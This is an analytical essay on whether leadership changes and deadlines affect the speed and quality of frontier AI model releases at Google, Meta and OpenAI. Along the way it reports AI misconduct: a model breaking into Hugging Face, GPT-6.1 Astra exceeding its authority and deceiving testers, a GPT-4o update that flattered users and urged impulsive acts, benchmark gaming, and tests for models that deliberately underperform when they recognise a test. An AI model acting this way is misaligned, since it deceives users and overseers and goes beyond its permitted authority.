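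Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back. The first point is right, since the model that broke into Hugging Face had never been released. Internal use would also create a new conflict between units, because researchers would work with the best model while product teams sold a weaker one, and chips running the internal model would be unavailable to customers. A company could then look slow by public measures of release pace while its research sped up.

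### Records that would separate the explanations

Companies already hold most of the records that could settle these arguments. The table shows what to look for in them.

| Record | Points to a technical cause | Points to an organisational cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dated test results | The model keeps failing until shortly before launch | The model passes, then waits for weeks |
| Compute records | The company has too few chips for any sensible plan | Enough chips exist, but they go to less useful work or sit idle during a dispute |
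| Decision logs | Leaders hear of a failure quickly and act on it | The news travels slowly, or leaders overrule a sound warning |

The most useful dates for GPT-6.1 Astra would be when a researcher first saw the model exceed its authority, when the advisory group heard about it and when the leadership decided. For Gemini 3.5 Pro, they would be those of each coding test and any approvals that followed. Companies could publish these dates without revealing how their models work or how to attack them.

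A proposal by OpenAI could produce such records. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become safety cases, the organised, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. The guidelines also cover investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and a document written to justify continuing a run may omit the dispute that preceded it, so outsiders would still need the decision log.

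Even with complete records, some delays couldn't be divided cleanly between technical and organisational causes. Suppose a fault takes 20 days to fix, but the news takes 15 days to reach anyone who can order the repair, and the launch is 35 days late. Without the fault there would have been no delay, so all 35 days can be attributed to a technical cause. With prompt reporting the delay would have been 20 days, so 15 of the same 35 can also be attributed to an organisational one. A manager deciding what to change before the next launch should care most about those 15 days, because prompt reporting can be arranged in advance and the next fault probably can't be predicted.

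## Whether putting one leader in charge speeds up releases

Giving one executive authority over all the units involved can get bad news to the right person sooner and let that person settle disputes between the units. Google made such a change on 5 August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind. Eight weeks later the company announced Gemini 4 Argon. But Google had started training Gemini 4 before August, and Kavukcuoglu was already running the project, so the timing doesn't show that the change sped up the release.

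### What a single leader can save

A single leader mainly saves the time that units spend waiting for a decision. Suppose a flagship model takes 300 days from plan to release, and disputes over chips, data or launch conditions take up 30 of them. A leader who settles each dispute in a third of the time saves 20 days, or about 7%, but training takes as long as before. To bring the release forward by three months, the leader would have to prevent a larger loss, such as months of work on a model that the company ends up abandoning.

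Google has had disputes that a single leader could end. 凤凰网's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Hassabis and Google Cloud's Thomas Kurian disagreed before January 2025 over how quickly to develop product features. Google then moved AI Studio into DeepMind, which gave Hassabis authority over its features. According to a November 2026 Financial Times report cited in the same article, Kavukcuoglu's dual role as head of DeepMind and chief AI architect helps him coordinate the chip, cloud and main product teams and resolve fights over TPUs.

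A company that puts one leader in charge may take longer to discover that leader's mistakes, because it no longer has rival managers with separate budgets who can keep working on ideas the leader has rejected.

### Five reorganisations and the models that followed

The table lists five changes that gave one leader more control, four at Google and one at Meta. It gives the months from each change to the public release of the company's next flagship model.

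| Date | What changed | Next flagship | Months between | Standing against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, February 2024 | 10 | Slightly ahead of GPT-4 in Google's tests, 11 months after GPT-4's release |
| January 2025 | Google moved AI Studio and the Gemini programming interface into DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 2 to 3 | First in a popular ranking based on users' votes |
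| June 2025 | Google made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect | Gemini 3, November 2025 | 5 | Ahead on many benchmarks, but only briefly |
| June to August 2025 | Meta put nearly all its AI teams under Alexandr Wang | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 8 to 9 | Competitive in general, behind in coding |
| August 2026 | Google put Kavukcuoglu in charge of DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 2 | Level with the leaders on some benchmarks, behind on others |

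The number of months between a reorganisation and the next release depends heavily on when the company reorganised. If the change comes late in a model's development, the wait after it will be short whether or not it sped up the work. When Google's new leader took charge on 5 August 2026, the company had gone 260 days without a new flagship generation. Argon's public release came 69 days later, so nearly four-fifths of the wait had passed before the change.

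The January 2025 change is a useful comparison because it moved people who built developer tools, which should have had almost no effect on the next model. Gemini 2.5 Pro still followed within three months. The two-month wait after the August 2026 change is therefore weak evidence that the change sped up a release.

Google also reorganises so often that a release is likely to come soon after a reorganisation by chance alone. According to 凤凰网, it combined its general-purpose model teams further in April 2024 and moved the Gemini app team into DeepMind that October. Together with the four Google changes in the table, these make six reorganisations in the 40 months from April 2023 to August 2026. About 26 of those months fell within half a year after a reorganisation, so a flagship model released on a random date had about a 65% chance of coming that soon after one.

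Of the five changes, the 2023 merger is the most likely to have sped up releases. Brain and DeepMind had each been training large language models, and a combined lab could put their chips and people into a single model. But the two labs were reportedly already building Gemini together by late March 2023, about three weeks before the merger. On 10 May, less than three weeks after the merger, Pichai said publicly that Gemini was in training. The labs' cooperation may therefore have mattered more than the merger itself, although the merger probably made it easier for them to keep working together.

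The merged lab also had one chief executive, but no one person was in charge of its main model. Two of the people who spoke to Cai said that Hassabis passed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. Four described Kavukcuoglu as the central figure in shaping Gemini's direction in the months after his 2025 promotion. Supporters of central control can therefore say it arrived at Google in 2023, 2025 or 2026, and which models they credit to it depends on the date they choose.

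Anyone who credits the 2025 appointment for Gemini 3 must also assign it some of the blame for Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship that Google abandoned, because Kavukcuoglu oversaw model development during both. The time between flagship releases did not shrink. Gemini 3 came about eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Argon came almost 11 months after Gemini 3, or about eight months after the February 2026 Pro model if that counts as a flagship.

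At Meta, Wang argued for central control in an August 2025 memo (quoted in Glover, 2025, *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*). He conceded that reorganisations can be disruptive but said this one would help Meta "reach superintelligence with more velocity over the long term". The heads of research, products and infrastructure would all report to him. Wang did not say in the memo that Shengjia Zhao, the labs' chief scientist, would also report to him.

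Meta's releases did not speed up at first. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark in April 2026, so the wait was about a year both before and after the change. The second wait was partly because Wang's team started again, reportedly scrapping Behemoth, the large model that Meta had been developing. Muse Wonder, Meta's strongest model, came out six months after Muse Spark, which fits Wang's promise of speed in the long term. By then, however, Meta had partly reversed the centralisation by giving Bosworth an AI unit of his own.

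### Google before and after August 2026

Google's plans for Gemini 4 were well advanced before Hassabis stepped aside. On 21 July the company said it had begun its most ambitious pre-training run yet, 李 reported in *谷歌AI突然“开火*. Haranas quotes Pichai telling investors on the next day's earnings call that he was "very excited by the progress I'm seeing internally" on the model. Google had therefore settled the model's size and most of its data mix at least 15 days before the change.

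The run of releases that followed in the autumn was also part of an earlier plan. When an analyst at Barclays questioned Google's pace on the July call, Pichai replied that updates to the Gemini 4 series would come almost monthly, according to IT之家's *皮查伊驳斥谷歌AI落后论调，透露Gemini 4将近乎按月迭代* (2026). Google then went faster than that:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Google says pre-training of Gemini 4 has begun |
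| 5 August | Kavukcuoglu takes over DeepMind |
| 30 September | Google announces Argon and gives it to selected cybersecurity partners |
| 13 October | Argon opens to developers, businesses and consumers |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon opens to the same groups |
| 12 November | Google introduces Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 18 November | Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon |

Carbon, like Argon, went first to cybersecurity companies (Moon, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*). When Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the wider release in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) called Carbon "our strongest model". Argon had therefore been Google's strongest public model for 28 days. The other two models, Hydrogen and Neon, are cheaper. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a fast model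 for everyday agent tasks, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promised frontier-level coding and analysis at a lower cost.

These models restored much of Google's standing. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Argon was comparable to OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus on key coding and cybersecurity benchmarks. Google also said Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which tests models on finance, law, tax and coding work, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*. *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026), a Fortune newsletter, judged that the model put Google back in the race but noted that some employees doubted its practical value. *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that Neon reached third place on an intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

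The August change made little difference to who ran Gemini. Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had taken over model development more than a year earlier, and as chief AI architect he already reported to Pichai. At a meeting for all DeepMind staff on 6 August, the lab's leaders said he would stay in charge of Gemini and daily work would remain the same. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that he had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases.

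Kavukcuoglu gained the final say on major DeepMind decisions. According to 凤凰网, he became responsible for frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers, as well as for the models. This wider authority could have helped with post-training, testing and the launch plan in the eight weeks before Argon's announcement. He could also have moved people from Gemini 3.5 Pro to Gemini 4. But only two days after he took over, SemiAnalysis reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had been cancelled. If that report was right, Google may well have made the decision before the leadership change.

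The best evidence that something went faster than expected is an outside forecast. In late July, the technology site 9to5Google predicted from the timing of Google's past releases that Gemini 4 would arrive in November or December, according to IT之家's *谷歌CEO皮查伊证实Gemini 4已投入训练，有望年底发布* (2026). Argon opened to the public 19 days before that period began. The forecast came before the change, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result.

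This is only one forecast, by a news site that didn't know Google's schedule. Pichai had sounded confident about Gemini 4 before the change, so Google may already have been aiming for early autumn. The forecast was wrong by about three weeks if it meant any Gemini 4 model, but right if it meant the strongest one, Carbon, which came out well inside the predicted period.

Google had reason to hurry under any leader, because other companies were releasing new flagships. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. OpenAI is also a counterexample, because it put Greg Brockman in charge of all its products in May and still cancelled a flagship in September when the model failed its safety tests.

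### Recovery after a bad year

Companies usually replace leaders after poor results, and poor results are often followed by better ones even without a change of leader. Suppose the time between a company's flagship releases averages eight months and varies by chance, with a standard deviation of two months. If the company reorganises only after a gap of more than ten months, the gaps that lead to reorganisations will average about 11 months. The next gap will still average eight, so releases will seem to have sped up by about three months even if the new leader has no effect.

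Real delays partly persist, because a lab that is short of chips one year will probably be short the next. If half of the excess delay carries over, the next gap averages 9.5 months and the illusory speedup shrinks to a month and a half, which is still more than twice the 20 days that faster decisions saved in the earlier example.

Axios reported that Google did not attribute the August change to delays. Hassabis wrote to staff that he wanted to spend more time on science and on larger questions about artificial general intelligence. If that was the only reason, the change makes a better test, because bad results didn't determine its timing. But Pichai wrote in a memo the same day that Google had "to accelerate all this work", and the company's most anticipated model was then about five weeks past its June deadline, so the delays probably influenced the decision to some extent.

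Investors and former employees expected Google to decline. Its shares fell 4% on the day, and Rohan Anil, a former Google engineer who had co-founded a startup, wrote "it's so over" on X. Two months later Google had a competitive flagship model. The forecasts of decline and the later praise for the new structure were both weak because they assumed that a change of leader would quickly show in the models.

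Spending also tends to rise around the time a new leader takes over. Alphabet raised its planned capital spending by another $15 billion in July, two weeks before Kavukcuoglu's promotion. Chips bought with that money almost certainly came too late to train Argon, but they will help train its successors, the first models planned entirely under the new arrangement. If those models are good, it will be hard to tell how much was due to Kavukcuoglu's leadership and how much to the extra chips.

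Meta's case is even harder to interpret because Wang arrived along with so many other new people. By mid-August 2025 the company had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers from its competitors, over 20 of them from OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Glover cites. Several received pay packages worth at least $100 million. Meta then stopped hiring into the division, except for hires Wang personally approved.

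### What reorganising costs

Gemini's technical co-leads, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left to start a company called Discovery Loop on the same day that Google promoted Kavukcuoglu. Constantin (2026) points out in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* that Pichai's memo mentioned two founders, Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, while the startup's website also listed Vinyals and Quoc Le. With Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI in June, Google lost three of Gemini's technical leaders in about two months.

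Google told Axios that Dean's departure was unconnected to the change in leadership. In a Wired interview that Constantin cites, the founders said the idea for their company had come together only weeks earlier, which gives Google's account some support. Several other Google employees said publicly that they had resigned for a different reason, the company's April agreement to let the US military use its technology. But even if the reorganisation drove nobody away, the departures make its effects harder to judge, because the new leader has to work without the people who left.

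Losing these people would hardly have slowed Argon, which was already in training. It could matter much more for a model Google begins in 2027, when researchers need someone to judge which of many small experiments deserve a large run. Faster decisions can help a release within weeks, but the effects of losing experienced researchers may take a year or more to appear. The first model released after a reorganisation will therefore tend to reflect more of the benefit than the harm.

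Putting one leader in charge may also harm independent research. Google did not immediately tell the departing leaders' staff what would happen to their teams or to their projects outside Gemini, which made some of them anxious, according to Cai. At the August meeting, the leaders also said that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Hassabis had been a chief executive, but his successor was only a senior vice president, which some employees took as a sign that the lab was losing influence.

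The change may also protect some long-term work. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and planned to focus on how AI could advance science and change society. He now has fewer management duties and more time for research, but less direct control over chips and staff. He may therefore not be able to protect a project that Kavukcuoglu would rather close.

Meta went further with FAIR, the research lab it had long run much like a university department. In an August 2025 memo, Wang called FAIR an "innovation engine" whose work would feed directly into TBD Lab's training runs. FAIR's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Meta for over a decade, would now report to Wang. LeCun left within months to start a company. Focusing a lab on the next training run will probably improve that run, but it makes the lab less likely to find a method that would make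 current models obsolete, and any such loss may not be apparent for years.

Reorganisations also use up working time. Suppose everybody loses three weeks learning their new jobs and finding out whom to ask, then works 5% faster. The company would need 60 weeks to recover the lost time. Google's six changes since 2023 came eight months, or about 35 weeks, apart on average, so at that rate each new change would come before the company had recovered the time lost to the previous one. With a 10% gain, Google would recover the time in 30 weeks and gain slightly more than it lost before the next change.

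Meta left itself much less time. Glover noted that the August 2025 restructuring was the company's fourth in less than six months. If employees lost three weeks to each restructuring, they would have lost 12 weeks out of 26. Most probably weren't affected by all four, so the true loss was smaller. But Meta created the AGI Foundations unit in May and dissolved it in August, sending its members to product, infrastructure and research teams.

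By its fourth reorganisation, Meta had not kept any structure long enough to find out whether it worked. Luke Pierce, a consultant, told Glover that the changes were a sign of a company "being intentional" with a new technology, which is a fair defence of only the first one or two.

### A fairer test

A convincing comparison would use models whose pre-training began after the new leader took over. Argon does not meet this condition, and Carbon probably does not either. Google's first suitable flagship will be one planned and trained after 5 August 2026. The best measure would be the time from the start of pre-training to public release, together with the gap between the planned and actual release dates. The comparison should also include cancelled models, because a company could otherwise appear fast by abandoning its late ones.

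The comparison also needs companies that had equally bad years and kept their leaders. If both groups recover at the same rate, the reorganisations did little. Departures due to illness or retirement would be especially informative, because poor results would not have caused the change. Frontier developers may have had too few of these. Chip designers or large software companies could then supply some evidence, though their products don't depend on a single enormous training run.

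Even a good comparison would need many releases. If gaps between flagships have a standard deviation of two months, as assumed earlier, a researcher would need about 63 gaps after reorganisations and 63 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-month improvement at the usual statistical standard. The whole industry has not produced that many. Detecting a three-month improvement would take only about seven of each, so researchers might eventually find a large effect using public release dates, but they can't find the modest one that faster decisions would most plausibly produce.

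Companies could learn more by studying disputes than releases, because a large developer may have dozens of arguments a year over chips, data and launch conditions but only one or two flagship releases. Google could compare how long these arguments took to settle in the year before August 2026 and the year after, and how often the leader later reversed the decision. If the time fell from three weeks to one and reversals didn't increase, central control would have done what its supporters claim. To find out how much sooner a model reached users as a result, Google would also need to know which arguments had delayed its release.

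## Whether deadline pressure lowers the quality of released models

A company that settles its internal arguments faster may release a worse model sooner. Quality here means performance on tests, as shown by benchmark scores or rankings; usefulness to people in their own work; and safe behaviour, which includes not deceiving users, not encouraging dangerous plans and not going beyond what users have authorised.

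A rushed release can improve one aspect of quality and harm another. Suppose a company brings a launch forward by two weeks and makes up the time by halving its safety tests. The weights are the same, so the benchmark scores don't change, and users get a more capable model two weeks early. They also get any flaw that the missing tests would have caught. The company publishes the scores on launch day, but the flaw may take months to appear, so managers who are short of time have a reason to cut the safety tests first.

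Deadlines can also get the blame for problems caused by pressure to score well on a chosen measure, such as a public ranking or users' ratings. Unlike a deadline, which leaves a team with less time, this pressure changes how the team spends its time. Extra weeks can then make the model worse, because the team spends them raising the score.

### Llama 4

In the spring of 2025, Meta was under pressure to regain ground with Llama 4, a year after developers had praised Llama 3. Shortly before the release, two people familiar with the matter told The Information that Meta had postponed the model at least twice and might do so again. Llama 4 had done worse than Meta hoped on technical benchmarks, particularly in reasoning and math. Meta was also concerned that it was worse than OpenAI's models at humanlike voice conversation.

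The first Llama 4 models, released in April, did well on standard tests but struggled with long texts, according to The Decoder (2025). One of them, Maverick, also ranked high on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder reports that the experimental model consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also changed its rules and ranked the version that developers could download. According to AINews, that version ranked below older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5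 Pro.

Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and looked forward to seeing what developers would do with the open one. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules didn't expressly forbid custom entries and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". The label was accurate, but it didn't warn developers that they could learn little from the ranking about the model available to them.

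Lack of time doesn't explain the special version, because tuning a model for one ranking takes work that a team racing to meet a date could have spent on the model it was about to release. The missed dates may still have contributed indirectly, since a team whose model has fallen short in reasoning has good reason to seek a score that makes the model look better.

Meta held back Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, when its engineers struggled to improve it enough. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had postponed the release first to June and then to "fall or later". Senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress. Meta had never publicly committed to a date and could probably have released a weaker Behemoth sooner. It took more time instead, but reportedly later scrapped the model.

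People at Meta told CNBC in December 2025 that the disappointing release was a major reason for Zuckerberg's change of strategy and for the reorganisation that took the AI division away from Cox. Many employees had expected the next big model, code-named Avocado, by the end of the year, but the plan had moved to the first quarter of 2026. Meta said there had been "no meaningful timing changes". TBD Lab, which was developing Avocado, released its first model on 8 April, eight days after that quarter ended. CNBC's sources also said that 70-hour weeks had become normal across Meta's AI teams, so the later date had not made the work less hurried.

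### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a flawed update in the same month, with no known deadline. It finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

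OpenAI builds such updates from many small changes, which staff often test separately before combining. This update was meant to make better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and to add fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early conclusion was that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

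A hypothetical example shows how changes that pass testing individually can do harm together. An honest answer earns 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from user ratings, while a flattering answer earns 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count *w* times as much as the main reward, the honest answer totals 0.8 + 0.5*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9*w*, so training favours honesty as long as *w* is below 0.5. If *w* starts at 0 and three changes each have the same effect as raising it by 0.2, training still favours honesty after any one or two of them. Staff who tested the changes one at a time would therefore find nothing wrong, but all three together bring *w* to 0.6, and training begins to favour flattery.

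OpenAI also tested the combined model on problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, and they seemed to like it. The company's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

The main warning came from experienced model designers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged flattery, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the company's pre-launch checks.

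Despite a few experts' unease, OpenAI launched the model because users in the test had reacted well, and later called this "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A brief A/B test can measure users' enjoyment of a flattering answer, but not the regret they may feel a month after following it.

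Delaying the launch wouldn't necessarily have helped, because running the same kind of test for longer would have brought in more of the same positive feedback. OpenAI needed to test for sycophancy or give more weight to its designers' judgement. Its review doesn't mention a deadline or a rival's launch. OpenAI chose the review's contents and could have left out commercial pressure, but it had little to gain from admitting that it had overruled its own experts.

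By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew there was a problem with the model's behavior. Staff changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a flaw that lasted a few days could reach many people.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give its experts' impressions more weight and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. The company appears to have kept its most important promise, to block launches over such problems, in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra largely because it was more deceptive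 than its predecessor in tests.

### GPT-5.2 and the date that moved forward

The release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 is a better test of deadline pressure. OpenAI had planned to launch the model later that month but moved it forward under pressure from competitors, according to a report by The Verge quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. The new target was 9 December. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* mentions that some employees reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

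OpenAI executives told Fortune (2025) that outside customers had been testing the model for "several weeks". If so, a working version existed before Altman declared the code red on 1 December. The testers included Notion, Box, Shopify, Zoom and the legal AI company Harvey.

The employees and the executives could both be right, because a model can be good enough for customers to test and still have faults that its makers would like to fix. However, delaying the launch until the last day of December would have given staff only 20 more days. That was enough time to adjust the model's behaviour and test it further, but not to carry out a new pre-training run.

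*OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reported that GPT-5.2 achieved outstanding results on some reasoning benchmarks and strong results in coding and mathematics. Users' views were more mixed. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Mowshowitz recommended the model for people who wanted just the facts or needed a model that followed instructions well. But he wrote that people strongly disliked its personality, and he preferred Claude Opus 4.5 for most non-coding questions.

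Those complaints don't show that 20 more days would have produced a better model. Users had called GPT-5 cold in August, long before the code red. The companies that tested GPT-5.2 in advance had little reason to care about its personality. They praised skills a business would pay for, namely using software tools and writing and debugging code.

According to Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2*, some OpenAI employees were uneasy about relying more on user feedback after earlier versions of ChatGPT had become too agreeable. Altman's code red had called for this greater reliance. Postponing GPT-5.2 to the end of December would not have addressed their concern, which was about how OpenAI judged its models rather than when it released them.

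### Safety tests that take days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model, while testers of GPT-4 had six months. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

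Automation can make up for much of the testing time lost to a deadline. If testers have a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw each day, they have about a 10% chance of finding it in five days (1 − 0.98⁵), 70% in 60 days and 97% in 180. If automation lets them do ten days' work in one, their chance of finding it in five days rises from 10% to 64%, which is still well below the 97% chance from 180 days of testing by hand.

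Automated tests also find only the kinds of flaw that someone has thought to look for. OpenAI could not have discovered the GPT-4o update's flattery by repeating its existing tests, because none of them measured it. The six months with GPT-4 gave people time to notice problems they had not expected. Faster tests are therefore a better answer to critics who worry about known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, than to those who worry about unexpected ones.

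A long testing period can make testing look more thorough than it was. Testers who start early get more time, but they work with an unfinished version that later training may change. A week with the final model could reveal more than a month with an early one. Companies seldom explain which version each group of testers had.

Evidence on testing time in 2026 is mostly indirect. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, dated October 2026, came out in the same month as the model's public release. This was a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025 before publishing its safety report. The Argon report covers independent outside testing and whether the model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, but a longer list of tests does not show how many days the testers had.

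Release dates give a rough idea of how long outsiders had to test a model. Selected cybersecurity partners had Argon for 13 days before Kavukcuoglu announced its public release. They received it mainly to strengthen their defences, and not all of them would have been looking for flaws in the model.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because the company's researchers had enough time to find the deception and OpenAI gave up an October launch as a result. But one cancelled model doesn't show how long testers usually get, or what they miss in models that pass.

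### Whether more time gives better models

Delays often haven't made models better, which counts against the view that haste makes them worse. Llama 4 disappointed developers after at least two postponements. Gemini 3.5 Pro was already months behind schedule when The Next Web reported that it had fallen short of Google's coding goals, and Google later abandoned it.

These examples are weaker evidence against delays than they appear, because companies mostly delay models that are already in trouble. If one model would score 60 on its planned release date and another would score 40, the company might release the stronger one on time and hold the weaker one for three months, raising its score to 50. The delay helped, but the delayed model still scores ten points lower than the other, so comparing only the finished models would wrongly suggest that delays do harm.

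A delayed model also has to improve faster than its competitors during the delay. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's February 2026 model, a score of 30 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Argon scored 53 a little over seven months later, so Google's large models gained about three points a month. If rivals improve at the same rate, a team that holds a model back for two months has to add more than six points to keep its place.

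Argon is the best recent example in favour of waiting. Google abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro and released Argon, which was built on a new pre-training run. The extra months helped because they gave Google time to start again. Another two months of work on the old model might have gained very little, since its coding had barely improved with new training data.

Delaying a release is most likely to help when staff already know what is wrong and how to fix it. The OpenAI employees who wanted more time for GPT-5.2 may have been in that position. Meta's engineers apparently were not when they postponed Behemoth for the second time.

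### Gemini 4's scores and its critics at Google

Google had announced no date for Argon's public release, and employees who told Bloomberg the model was weak at everyday coding complained about misleading test scores rather than haste. Two people familiar with the model thought it suffered from "benchmaxxing", the industry's term for focusing on standard tests at the expense of making a good product, according to Bloomberg. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, compared the practice to boasting about a child's exam results, which don't guarantee success in the real world.

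Mills also noted that developers can train a model to do well on benchmarks. Labs have a strong incentive to do this because customers often choose a model by its scores. More time doesn't remove the incentive, and a team that has kept people waiting for seven months may feel it more strongly.

*Google grapples with employee scepticism about new Gemini 4* (2026), The Star's reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that some Google staff believed Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra were improving faster than Gemini. They expected Gemini 4 to trail those models in some areas even at its best. Others thought Google had caught up. One person praised Argon's work with video and its cybersecurity skills.

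Google defended the model (Schoon, 2026, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*). According to 凤凰网, an employee familiar with the model's development said that Google had tested it rigorously, and denied that it did badly on messy, real-world code. Alphabet's shares had lost that day's gains after Bloomberg published the doubts, so the company had a financial reason to answer quickly. Google referred Bloomberg to Kavukcuoglu's remark that Google was always at the frontier, which did not address a specific complaint about designing websites.

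Independent tests soon supported Google's general claim. Argon scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, matching GPT-6 Astra and putting Google back among the top three labs. But Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. During Google's launch discount, a task cost $1.99 with Argon and $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra. At full price, Argon would cost $3.98 per task, about a fifth more than GPT-6 Astra.

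The results for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google gave to selected users four weeks after Argon, are more useful for judging the complaint about coding. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked the model first overall with a score of 59. Carbon also scored 59 on a separate index of coding agents, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The firm highlighted the coding result because Google had historically done poorly in that area, and it reported large coding gains over other Gemini models.

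Carbon also scored 126 points higher than Argon in a test of office work that uses Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons. By the usual Elo formula, evaluators would prefer Carbon's work to Argon's about 67% of the time. For presentation alone, the gain was 293 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 84%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Muse Wonder and Grok 4.7 still scored higher than Carbon overall.

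On these figures, the optimistic employees were right that Google had caught up with the leading labs, and the sceptics were right that Gemini 4 would trail its rivals in some areas. Carbon's rapid gains also make it more plausible that Argon had real weaknesses in practical work. But the presentation of office documents is a different skill from website design, so the specific complaint about Argon remains unproven.

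More benchmarks can't fully settle whether a lab has been benchmaxxing, or tuning its models to score well on benchmarks. Outside tests are harder to tune for than those a company picks for its announcements, but labs know which outside rankings customers read. The models people choose to use are better evidence, though default settings influence that choice. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Google replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon in the Gemini app in November. Argon had been open to consumers for only about five weeks. Google chose Neon, which is fast and cheaper, over Carbon, its highest-scoring model.
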